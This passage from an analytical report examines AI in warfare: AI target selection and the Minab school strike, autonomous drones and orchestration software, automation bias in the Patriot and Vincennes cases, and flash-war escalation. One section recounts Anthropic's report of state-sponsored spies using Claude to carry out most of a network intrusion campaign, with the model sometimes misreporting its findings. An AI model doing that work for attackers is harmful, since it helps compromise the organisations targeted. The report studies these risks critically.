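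In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", a shortage that faster planning could not fix.

The number of targets also does not show that they were the right ones. A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab, apparently because of outdated intelligence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

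### Does Russia use AI to plan its raids?

On 6 October 2026 Yurii Cherevashenko, a deputy commander of Ukraine's air force, told a parliamentary commission that Russia was using AI to plan attacks on cities. He pointed to long attacks on Odesa in which one wave followed another almost without a break. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russians use AI to plan attacks on cities* quotes his opinion that this "would be extremely difficult" without AI. He was confident that Russia used AI at least to plan routes and recognise targets, but said the scale was hard to assess.

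This is an inference from the pattern of the raids. Cherevashenko did not cite captured software, intercepted orders or a prisoner's account, and Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Romanian report on his testimony, makes the same point. The inference is plausible, because a planner with hundreds of drones, several launch sites and a map of Ukrainian defences has too many combinations to compare by hand. But ordinary scheduling software or patient staff working from a timetable can also space out waves.

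The little other evidence is mixed. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters in April that he was worried about Russia's growing use of AI in planning, which could greatly shorten the preparation for each strike, according to The Star's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). The Star does not name the commander, who may have been Cherevashenko, so this may not be a second opinion. RUSI, however, argued in July that a mission-planning app lets one team direct tens of long-range drones, and that Russia's salvos of hundreds had been less efficient than its smaller ones because it lacked such software. Both could be right if Russia improved its planning over the summer or uses AI for only some raids.

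If Cherevashenko is right, AI mainly helps Russia attack more often and choose better routes. A drone on a route planned by AI flies no faster than one on a route planned by an officer, and radar detects both at the same distance if they approach at the same height. A better route may avoid that radar altogether and give the crew less warning, but this results from good planning rather than faster decisions in flight. Shorter pauses between waves also strain the crews, who need that time to reload and rest.

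Ukraine is developing similar tools. In late September its defence ministry presented SPECTR, which analyses battlefield data, tries to predict what Russian forces will do and drafts options for commanders. Several units are testing it, according to Adevărul.

### Drones from boats

Attacks that cross from one domain to another do not need AI. Ukraine has destroyed expensive air-defence systems with small drones launched from uncrewed boats. RUSI compares these attacks to the raids that commandos once made in inflatable boats. The boat carries the drones past the defences on land, and the drones fly the last stretch.

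RUSI does not describe how these raids were planned, but nothing in its account suggests that software planned them. People can plan such an attack by choosing the radar, working out where the boat has to stop, and telling the drone pilots when to be ready. Orchestration software has little to coordinate when an attack uses one boat and a few drones. It becomes more useful with twenty boats, because each one that breaks down changes what the other nineteen should do.

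### A large model gives orders to smaller ones

The clearest public test of AI assigning tasks to different kinds of vehicle is a demonstration by Scout AI, an American start-up, at an undisclosed site in central California. Scout AI (2026) released a video of the demonstration in February and said it had used real vehicles, with no script and no manual control.

A person first gave the system, Fury Orchestrator, an order in ordinary language. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives the example "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation". According to Jacobs, in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) then planned the mission and divided it among models about a tenth of that size, which ran on the ground vehicle and the drones.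 The smaller models issued their own commands to the software that drives and flies the machines.

The vehicle drove to its assigned position and released the drones. They searched for the truck and shared what their sensors found, according to NextGen Defense, which based its account on the company's footage. One drone flew into the truck and exploded, while another watched and produced a report. No person intervened in the minutes between the order and the explosion.

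This was orchestration in the strict sense, because one program gave different tasks to vehicles in two domains, land and air. Having the smaller models on the vehicles probably also helps, since each vehicle can continue its task if it loses contact with the large model.

If the order was like the example, a person had chosen the particular truck and described where it was, and the models only worked out how to reach and recognise it. The last human decision came a few minutes before impact, much later than in the Saudi attack. The risk is that the software could pick the wrong truck. If there had been two blue trucks near the airfield, it would have had to choose between them, and no person would have checked the choice.

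The test also provides little evidence for the claim by Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, that the system is more adaptable than older military systems, which follow fixed scripts. The target was an unarmed truck, and none of the reports mentions jamming, decoys, a lost drone or anything else that would have forced the models to change the plan. The company expected the system to need at least another year of development before it was ready for use. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the United States needs this kind of experiment to stay competitive, but warned that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably when civilian versions sometimes fail at much simpler tasks, such as online shopping.

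In October 2026, DARPA tested four uncrewed ground vehicles at Fort Knox, Kentucky, as Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, but fired a simulated rocket only with a human operator's approval. The operator received a tip and satellite images, then sent the group to search the area. One vehicle scouted ahead while the others waited, then moved up to support it. Three of the four carried drones. DARPA had planned further tests with serving soldiers for December.

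### The Pentagon's orchestrator

The Pentagon wants software like this for its whole range of uncrewed vehicles. In January 2026 it opened a competition with up to $100 million in awards for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes technology that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution" and should work with any make of vehicle.

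Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, said in the announcement that people should be able to command machines by stating the effects they want, the limits, the timing and the priorities in plain language, rather than clicking through menus. This could shorten the time an operator spends on each instruction, and the fan-out formula shows how much that matters. But plain language is less exact than a menu. An order to stop anything leaving a harbour might or might not include a fishing boat. A human subordinate who was unsure would probably ask, and the software would need to do the same.

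Donovan also said that the human, whom he called "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. The announcement does not say that this person has to approve each attack. In the same statement, he said he wanted to act at greater speed and "overwhelm our adversaries". That speed can conflict with human understanding, because it takes time to understand why a fleet of machines is doing something.

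On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across multiple domains, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A Navy SEAL involved in the programme said it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test the software on live vehicles and consider whether it reduces the operator's workload, but that the Pentagon will publish the results only after the competition ends. So there are no public figures yet for how many vehicles one person managed, how many other people helped, or how often the software misunderstood an order.

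### Changing the plan during the attack

Software needs information about what has happened to adjust a plan, and in war that information is often missing. In the example of the three drones, a drone that stops transmitting may only have lost its radio, in which case replacing it would waste a weapon. But if the software waits for confirmation, the chance to attack may pass.

Small groups of similar drones, such as the groups of three that Ukrainian units fly with Swarmer's software, already make simple adjustments in combat. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes captured V2Us, the Russian drones whose coloured wings set the order of attack. Ukrainian technicians who took them apart found no communication parts that an operator could use to control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. CSIS concludes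 that the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon that selects its own targets, and notes that it has caused civilian casualties. A human therefore probably makes the last decision at launch. However, V2Us still operate as a group of identical aircraft in one domain and switch targets by a simple rule.

Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* goes much further. It describes Russian drones that change their tasks during an attack in response to the weather and Ukrainian air defences, and Ukrainian interceptors that respond just as autonomously, while people only observe. It cites no particular raid. Its account also conflicts with Veselov's finding that Russia's long-range drones generally follow assigned routes, and with the mesh radios that let Russian pilots steer some of them manually. Even target recognition, a simpler task, is unreliable. Rob Lee,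 a specialist on Russian defence, said in December that AI-equipped Russian drones were striking Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia but still made many errors in recognising targets, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

NODA AI (2026), a company, makes the boldest claim about adjusting missions across several domains. In August it announced a $100 million Pentagon contract for software that combines weapons, sensors and "non-kinetic" means, a term that usually covers jamming and cyberattacks. The company says missions will continue in line with the commander's intent as conditions change and communications fail, and that current autonomy software cannot do this. The contract shows that the Pentagon takes the idea seriously, but the announcement describes no test in which the software replanned after losing part of its force.

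Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, expects separate AI systems to merge into one network that oversees the whole battlefield. He told Reuters that this could lead to a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the war continues, according to Kiprinform's *Ukraine says AI is reshaping warfare and could define battlefield advantage*. This is a forecast, and his centre is one of the organisations trying to build such a network.

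### AI in cyberspace

Cyberspace is the domain where software has come closest to running a whole operation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, breaking in and sorting through what it found. At its busiest, the AI made several requests a second, faster than any human team could.

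People still chose the target organisations and built the system that kept Claude working. They also stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking at a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. This is close to having a human in the loop for the main decisions and out of it for the rest. It resembles delegation in advance, except that people came back several times during the intrusion.

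Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. This account comes from Anthropic, which could see how its model was used but has a commercial interest in how people view the model's abilities and the company's vigilance. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a similar campaign today might need less human help.

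An AI system can adjust its plan more easily in a computer network than on a battlefield. In a network, it can see the results of most actions within seconds, and a failed attempt usually doesn't prevent another. A drone that attacks the wrong truck can't try again. Success in a network is therefore weak evidence for success on a battlefield. The network operation was also espionage, not an attempt to destroy anything.

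### Has anyone joined the two?

No public case appears to combine AI-run cyberattacks and physical attacks in one operation that adapts as it goes. Maven helped people choose what to bomb, Scout AI's models directed vehicles on a test range, and the spies in Anthropic's report operated only in computer networks. A government might well keep such an operation secret, so the lack of a public case doesn't rule one out, but anyone who describes such attacks as an existing threat is relying on a forecast.

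Armed forces have combined cyber and physical attacks without AI. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, a cyberattack that the European Union attributed to Russia disabled a satellite network that Ukraine's forces used. Planners needed only a shared start time to coordinate the two attacks. An adaptive operation would have to use the result of one attack to adjust the other while both were under way.

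Suppose AI breaks into an air-defence unit's network and switches off its radar screens so that drones can fly through the gap. Drones flying 200 km at 184 km/h need 65 minutes to arrive. The software may need only seconds to switch off the screens, but if it does so when the drones take off, the defenders have an hour to repair them. If it waits until the drones are close, the attacking commander has most of an hour to approve or cancel that step. The cyberattack would leave people too little time to decide only if the drones were already circling a minute or two from the target.

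The defenders are in a worse position. A crew whose screens go blank can't tell at first whether it is facing a technical fault or the start of a raid, and the people who repair the network may not be in contact with the people who fire the guns. Firing faster would not help a crew that can't locate its targets. Microphones or observers that do not depend on the same network would help more.

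## Does faster combat take decisions away from people?

Speed can take a decision away from the person formally in charge of it. An officer who approves hundreds of recommendations may stop checking them. Even an officer who does check may see only what the software presents, without the uncertainty behind it. The officer may also have little left to decide, because whoever set the weapon's limits has already made the main choice.

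All of these have happened, but not all of them support the claim that machines leave people too little time to decide. In the deadliest recent case, a strike on an Iranian school, the attackers chose the date themselves, and there had been visible signs for years that the building was no longer military.

### When approval becomes routine

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. The habit is hard to notice from outside when the computer is usually right. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 990 are correct, a reviewer who approves them all unread is right 99% of the time, while one who studies each target, rejects no good ones and catches half of the bad ones is right 99.5% of the time. But the careless reviewer has approved ten bad targets instead of five, and each could be an attack on the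 wrong building.

An army would therefore have to test its reviewers to know whether they are really checking the targets. It could slip in targets it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers reject.

A fast pace probably makes the habit worse, because rejecting a target takes longer than approving it. To reject one, the reviewer has to find a reason and perhaps defend it to a commander who wanted the target. With enough targets, approving each one individually stops making sense. Small Wars Journal reports that the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. If all 64 took off within a minute, one person would have less than a second for each, and could only sensibly approve them as a group.

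Longo argues that approval can become a formality even in an organisation that takes oversight seriously. Lawyers turn a principle such as human control into a procedure, and designers turn the procedure into a prompt that the operator must confirm. The operator is still responsible on paper but may have no practical way to interrupt or disagree. If something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system. Longo calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The argument comes from earlier literature, mostly about civil emergencies, so it needs checking against military cases.

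### The Patriot mistakes of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's computer uses features such as speed, height and flight path to classify what its radar detects. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire by itself.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The screen showed the supposed missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

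A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily check with units that had a wider view. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms.

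A person fired at the Tornado, so it would count as a case with a human in the loop, but the crew had almost nothing to go on except the computer's label and the lack of a reply from the aircraft. The people who wrote the classification criteria had settled much of the decision years earlier, without ever seeing this aircraft. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

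The other mistake was on 2 April, when a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, recounts in his 2018 book *Army of None* how the computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready. Nobody ordered a launch, but the battery had been set to automatic mode earlier, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

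In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that crews operated Patriot largely as an automatic system and that their training had taught them to trust its software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare: coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If only one friendly flight in 10,000 had produced a false missile track, crews would have seen about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of their alarms would have been false even though the software was right about 99.99% of the flights, so a crew told only that accuracy figure would trust the alarms far too much.

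John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who spent decades working on Patriot for the US Army, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. On this view, how much control people have depends on whether the crew knows how the software goes wrong, as well as on whether the weapon has an approve button.

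### Iran Air 655

People under pressure also mislabel things, so the danger would remain without the computer's label. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 seven minutes after it took off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people on board. O'Connor recalls that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings show that it was climbing steadily, as airliners do after take-off. One operator also reported a military identification code that the airliner was not sending, probably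 because his equipment had picked up another aircraft at the airport.

The investigators called what happened "scenario fulfillment": the crew expected an attack and unconsciously made the evidence fit. This time the ship's computers had recorded the correct altitude, but here too the crew depended on how a machine presented it. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it off a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

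The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was nearby, judged from the same aircraft's behaviour that it was not a threat. He was not in a gun battle, so this is not a fair comparison of the two crews, but it does show that three or four minutes could be enough to get the answer right. A simple program that compared successive altitudes and displayed "climbing" might have helped the crew of the Vincennes more than extra time. But if a program had been set to fire at any aircraft on that course that wasn't transmitting a friendly military code, it could have made the same mistake sooner.

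### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

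The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, but by 2016 the school was fenced off from the base and had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

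At least one American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for choosing targets, so the site stayed on record as a military facility. Seven years later, staff entered the site into Palantir's Maven system with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government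 is mainly responsible for the data, but said users of such tools often develop ideas of what the software does that differ from the contract's terms.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a different failing that CNN's sources described. They said the Pentagon's target databases contained alerts that some records were years out of date and needed another check, but senior commanders set the alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified. One source said the information was "obviously old".

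People trusted a machine too much in the first account and ignored a machine's warning in the second. Both accounts can be true because different people handled the target at different stages. Someone who overrides an alert may assume that a later check will catch any mistake, and someone at a later stage who sees no alert in Maven may assume that the earlier stages went well. It is not public whether the database alerts appeared on Maven users' screens. If they did not, the evidence for the target looked stronger to those users than it was.

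After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some. CENTCOM's staff had wrongly assumed they already had such a check. The new functions suggest that one was technically possible, but they don't prove that the earlier version of Maven malfunctioned.

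Human checks had also weakened. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Such teams map the civilians around a target and suggest ways to attack it that put them at less risk. Their review had become routine, though it was not compulsory. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave it out of planning. It is unclear whether a review would have led to a warning.

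Speed may have been partly to blame, but Iran did not force the pace. With Maven, staff prepared lists of proposed targets in several minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts. Investigators also said the order for an overwhelming first blow had left less time to settle the targets. But the United States and Israel decided when the war would start, and the school could not move. Twenty-five people could have checked 1,000 fixed sites in one working week, spending an hour on each. Commanders could also have left unverified sites out of the first day's attack, at the risk of missing a few real targets.

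Minab is therefore strong evidence that fast planning can reduce human approval to a formality, but it does little to show that people had no alternative, because they could have used the time Maven saved for checking. Instead, as former US official Steven Feldstein told O'Connor, leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory. Feldstein also warned that because software now combines so much of the intelligence, a design flaw can have outsized effects. Faulty software can introduce errors into every target list it helps produce, whereas a careless analyst affects only the targets that analyst handles.

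### What the official inquiry has released

The Pentagon had published none of the inquiry's findings by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike. CENTCOM began a formal investigation in March and chose a general from outside the command to lead it. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the investigation, he said, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. Admiral Cooper, who had ordered the investigation as head of CENTCOM, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency. By September, officials said the report had been almost complete for several months.

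Nearly everything known about the decisions inside CENTCOM therefore comes from anonymous officials. Commercial satellite images show that the building had visibly become a school, so whoever used the old record was wrong about a fact that anyone could check. No comparable evidence supports the claim that staff relied too much on AI, and testing it would require the record of what Maven displayed, who looked at it and for how long.

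The delay also has practical consequences. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past mistakes often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can repeat those errors faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, which is hard to teach while the most important example is secret.

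### Guns that have fired by themselves for decades

Armed forces have long used weapons that fire automatically in some situations, and few people have been troubled by the loss of control. The usual example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which engages missiles in roughly the last 1.5 km before they reach the ship. A missile at 300 m/s covers that distance in five seconds, too little time for anyone to look at a screen, understand it and approve a shot.

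The crew decides earlier, when they switch the Phalanx gun to automatic because an attack is likely. They can also stop it from firing while friendly aircraft are close. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within about a mile of the ship in the Red Sea, and nobody seriously argued that a sailor should have approved that shot.

Lundgren and Wood note that missile interceptors, anti-radiation missiles and landmines have fitted the American definition of an autonomous weapon for decades. A landmine and a Phalanx gun both attack without further approval, but people keep far more control over the Phalanx because its crew can switch it off a minute later. A landmine can still kill a farmer many years after the war in which it was buried.

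The limits on a Phalanx are tight mainly because of where it is used and what it shoots at. It covers a few square kilometres, usually at sea, and very little except a missile flies straight at a warship at such high speed. Even so, it has hit friendly forces. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and a few rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target. The crew ejected safely, and investigators found that a Japanese officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

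Limits on area and time matter because they determine how many objects a weapon could encounter and mistake for targets. Suppose a drone hunts for armoured vehicles in an area where two civilian vehicles of similar shape pass every hour, and its software mistakes such a vehicle for a target 1% of the time. Over six hours the expected number of mistakes is 2 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.12. Over a week it is about 3.4. Making the area ten times larger would raise both figures about tenfold. With the same software, a commander who authorises six hours in a small area can therefore predict the results fairly well, and much better than one who authorises a month over a whole province.

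None of this helps if the defenders never detect the weapon, as happened at Abqaiq. The US Army found that the drone that killed six soldiers at Shuaiba in Kuwait also went undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

### A drone that chose its target in Sweden

A Swedish test in January 2026 applied limits of this kind to an offensive weapon. The AI company Scaleout Systems supplied the software, and BAE Systems Bofors supplied the low-cost drone. A person pressed a button to start the mission. The drone searched for about 200 seconds and located several possible targets. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds and needed no radio link, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

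The drone chose which vehicle to attack (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*), but people had drawn its map and set its parameters, deciding where it could look and what it was looking for. They made those decisions at most five minutes and 20 seconds before the mission ended. In the 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia, the last human decision probably came two or three hours before the drones hit. The Swedish drone had much more freedom to choose its target, but the situation had far less time to change after its operators last looked at it.

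A designated pilot could also take over, but only with a working link, and the developers promote the drone as not needing one. If jamming cuts off the pilot, the limits set before launch are the only control left.

Those limits also depend on the software's accuracy. In a separate demonstration, the company estimated an object's distance from a single camera by comparing its apparent size with the actual size of that kind of object. If the software mistook a 4 m van 1 km away for an 8 m truck, it would place it 2 km away, because an object twice as long must be twice as far away to look the same size. Misidentifying an object can therefore make the software misjudge where it is, and perhaps whether it is inside the permitted area.

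Neither account of the January test mentions civilians, similar vehicles that the drone had to avoid attacking, or an enemy trying to deceive it. The test shows that a cheap drone can find and attack a vehicle within set limits, but not how often it would choose the wrong target in a busier place.

A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows how loose limits can lead to civilian deaths. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian investigators believe operators sent a small drone towards the general area of a petrol station and its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and its debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). The finding that software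 chose the target comes from Ukraine, which based it on wreckage that contained onboard computers but lacked antennas. If it is right, people still decided to send an explosive drone to a place where civilians were likely to be, and that decision mattered more than the software's choice of tank.

### Could machines start a war by accident?

So far the danger has been that a machine or a hurried crew attacks the wrong target. Several writers also fear that automatic systems on opposing sides could turn one mistake into a war before anyone steps in.

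Scharre calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, as trading programs reacted to each other's sales, American share prices fell by about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Stock exchanges have since tightened the rules that pause trading when prices move too fast. Scharre argues that no comparable authority can pause the fighting between two hostile armies.

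In their 2017 paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer described how fighting might begin without a human decision to fire. Two opposing swarms patrol close to each other during a crisis. Each has to react within seconds or risk destruction, so both sides let the software decide. Then one system mistakes a flash of sunlight for a rocket flame, or misreads a sudden turn, and fires, and the other fires back. Neither side could have tested for this beforehand, because rivals will not share their software so the two systems can be tested together.

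The speed of this escalation depends heavily on distance. If each system answers every incoming weapon with two of its own, one mistaken shot brings two in reply, then four, then eight, and the tenth reply has 1,024 weapons. If the swarms are 100 m apart and their drones fly at 50 m/s, each reply takes two seconds and the tenth lands after about 20. If they are 10 km apart, each reply takes 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the first shot hits, only the third reply would have landed, and commanders would have had time to notice and order their side to stop. A flash war therefore needs forces that are very close together, very fast weapons or attacks that travel through computer networks.

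In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, took a broader view, looking separately at the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over them. Speed alone can make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that expects to lose quickly has a reason to strike first. Rivals also can't easily tell how autonomous a weapon is, since the same drone can fly under remote control one day and by itself the next. Each side may therefore assume the worst and give its own weapons more autonomy than it would like.

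RAND tried the idea out in a wargame, which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented governments in a future East Asian crisis in which the United States and Japan faced China. Their forces included many uncrewed and autonomous systems, and players could choose how much human control to keep over their own systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game. Players also gave their machines more autonomy as a signal of resolve. This second finding is perhaps more worrying, because it suggests that leaders may loosen human control during a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm, and may do so because the danger makes the signal convincing. Wong and colleagues also found that crewed forces may deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones, since attacking a crewed force would kill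 people.

A single wargame can show how escalation might happen but not how likely it is, because its results depend on the scenario and rules the researchers wrote, and its players risk nothing by being bold. No war is known to have begun with two autonomous weapons reacting to each other.

The closest recent scare involved AI used for intelligence analysis. In spring 2026 an analyst at the US special operations command for the Pacific asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst used AI again to format the answer as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*. American forces prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air. The operation stopped only after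 people checked the intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which cites CNN's four anonymous sources.

The mistake was dangerous in that case because, once it was in the usual format, officers could not easily tell that it had started as a chatbot's guess. But ships and aircraft take hours to reach each other, which left time for someone to ask where the claim had come from.

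### Keeping slow decisions slow

Governments can let machines act within seconds when necessary and still take hours or days over larger decisions. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off that evening after hearing that it might kill 150 people. By his own account, the strike was about ten minutes away. Iran had destroyed a very expensive aircraft in moments, but the United States did not have to respond as quickly, and the fact that the drone had no crew made it easier to wait.

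Even the destruction of Flight 655 did not lead to a wider war between Iran and the United States. Iran took its case to the International Court of Justice. But Iran was exhausted after eight years of war with Iraq, so its restraint may have come more from weakness than from careful deliberation.

This reply works only if the fast weapons can't commit the government to anything larger. A gun that only defends its own base can't do this, but a system that automatically bombs the launch site can, particularly if the site is in another country. A weapon's limits therefore need to rule out automatic retaliation as well as attacks on the wrong objects.

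Leaders also need a source of information that does not depend on the system that raised the alarm. The warnings about Minab show that an alert may not be enough, because a commander in a hurry can dismiss it. A stronger rule would keep any target with an outdated record off the approval list until someone rechecks it, and would require a named officer to explain each exception in writing. This would take time, and a commander would have to accept fewer targets on the first day.

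The hardest condition to meet is that a government must be able to survive waiting while people check a warning. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. Five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal, so the country could risk waiting. Waiting is much riskier for a government that expects to lose its main weapons in the first few minutes. Hiding, moving or protecting those weapons would give its leaders more time than faster software could.

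## What have armed forces and governments done in response?

Armed forces have mostly responded by trying to buy more drones, and faster. Governments have meanwhile spent more than a decade discussing rules for autonomous weapons without agreeing on any binding ones. People on both sides of that debate talk about speed, but often mean different things. In most American memos on drones, the complaint is about slow purchasing. The claim that people react too slowly appears mainly in the Pentagon's non-public guidance on choosing targets.

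### From Replicator to a new command

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of cheap uncrewed vehicles within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The Pentagon also hired companies to write software that would let different vehicles work together. Two years later, the press reported deliveries in the hundreds.

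In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed bureaucracy for the shortage of drones and wrote that the department had failed to field them at the speed and in the numbers that modern war requires, according to Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone-buying practices* (2025). In June 2026 he put drones, counter-drone weapons and "swarming software" under a single office, as MeriTalk's *Hegseth Creates New Pentagon Role to Oversee Military Drone Programs* reports. He argued that the change was needed because America's adversaries together make millions of uncrewed systems a year. The new office also took charge of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had inherited the work of the Pentagon's Replicator drone program.

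On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that sets the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

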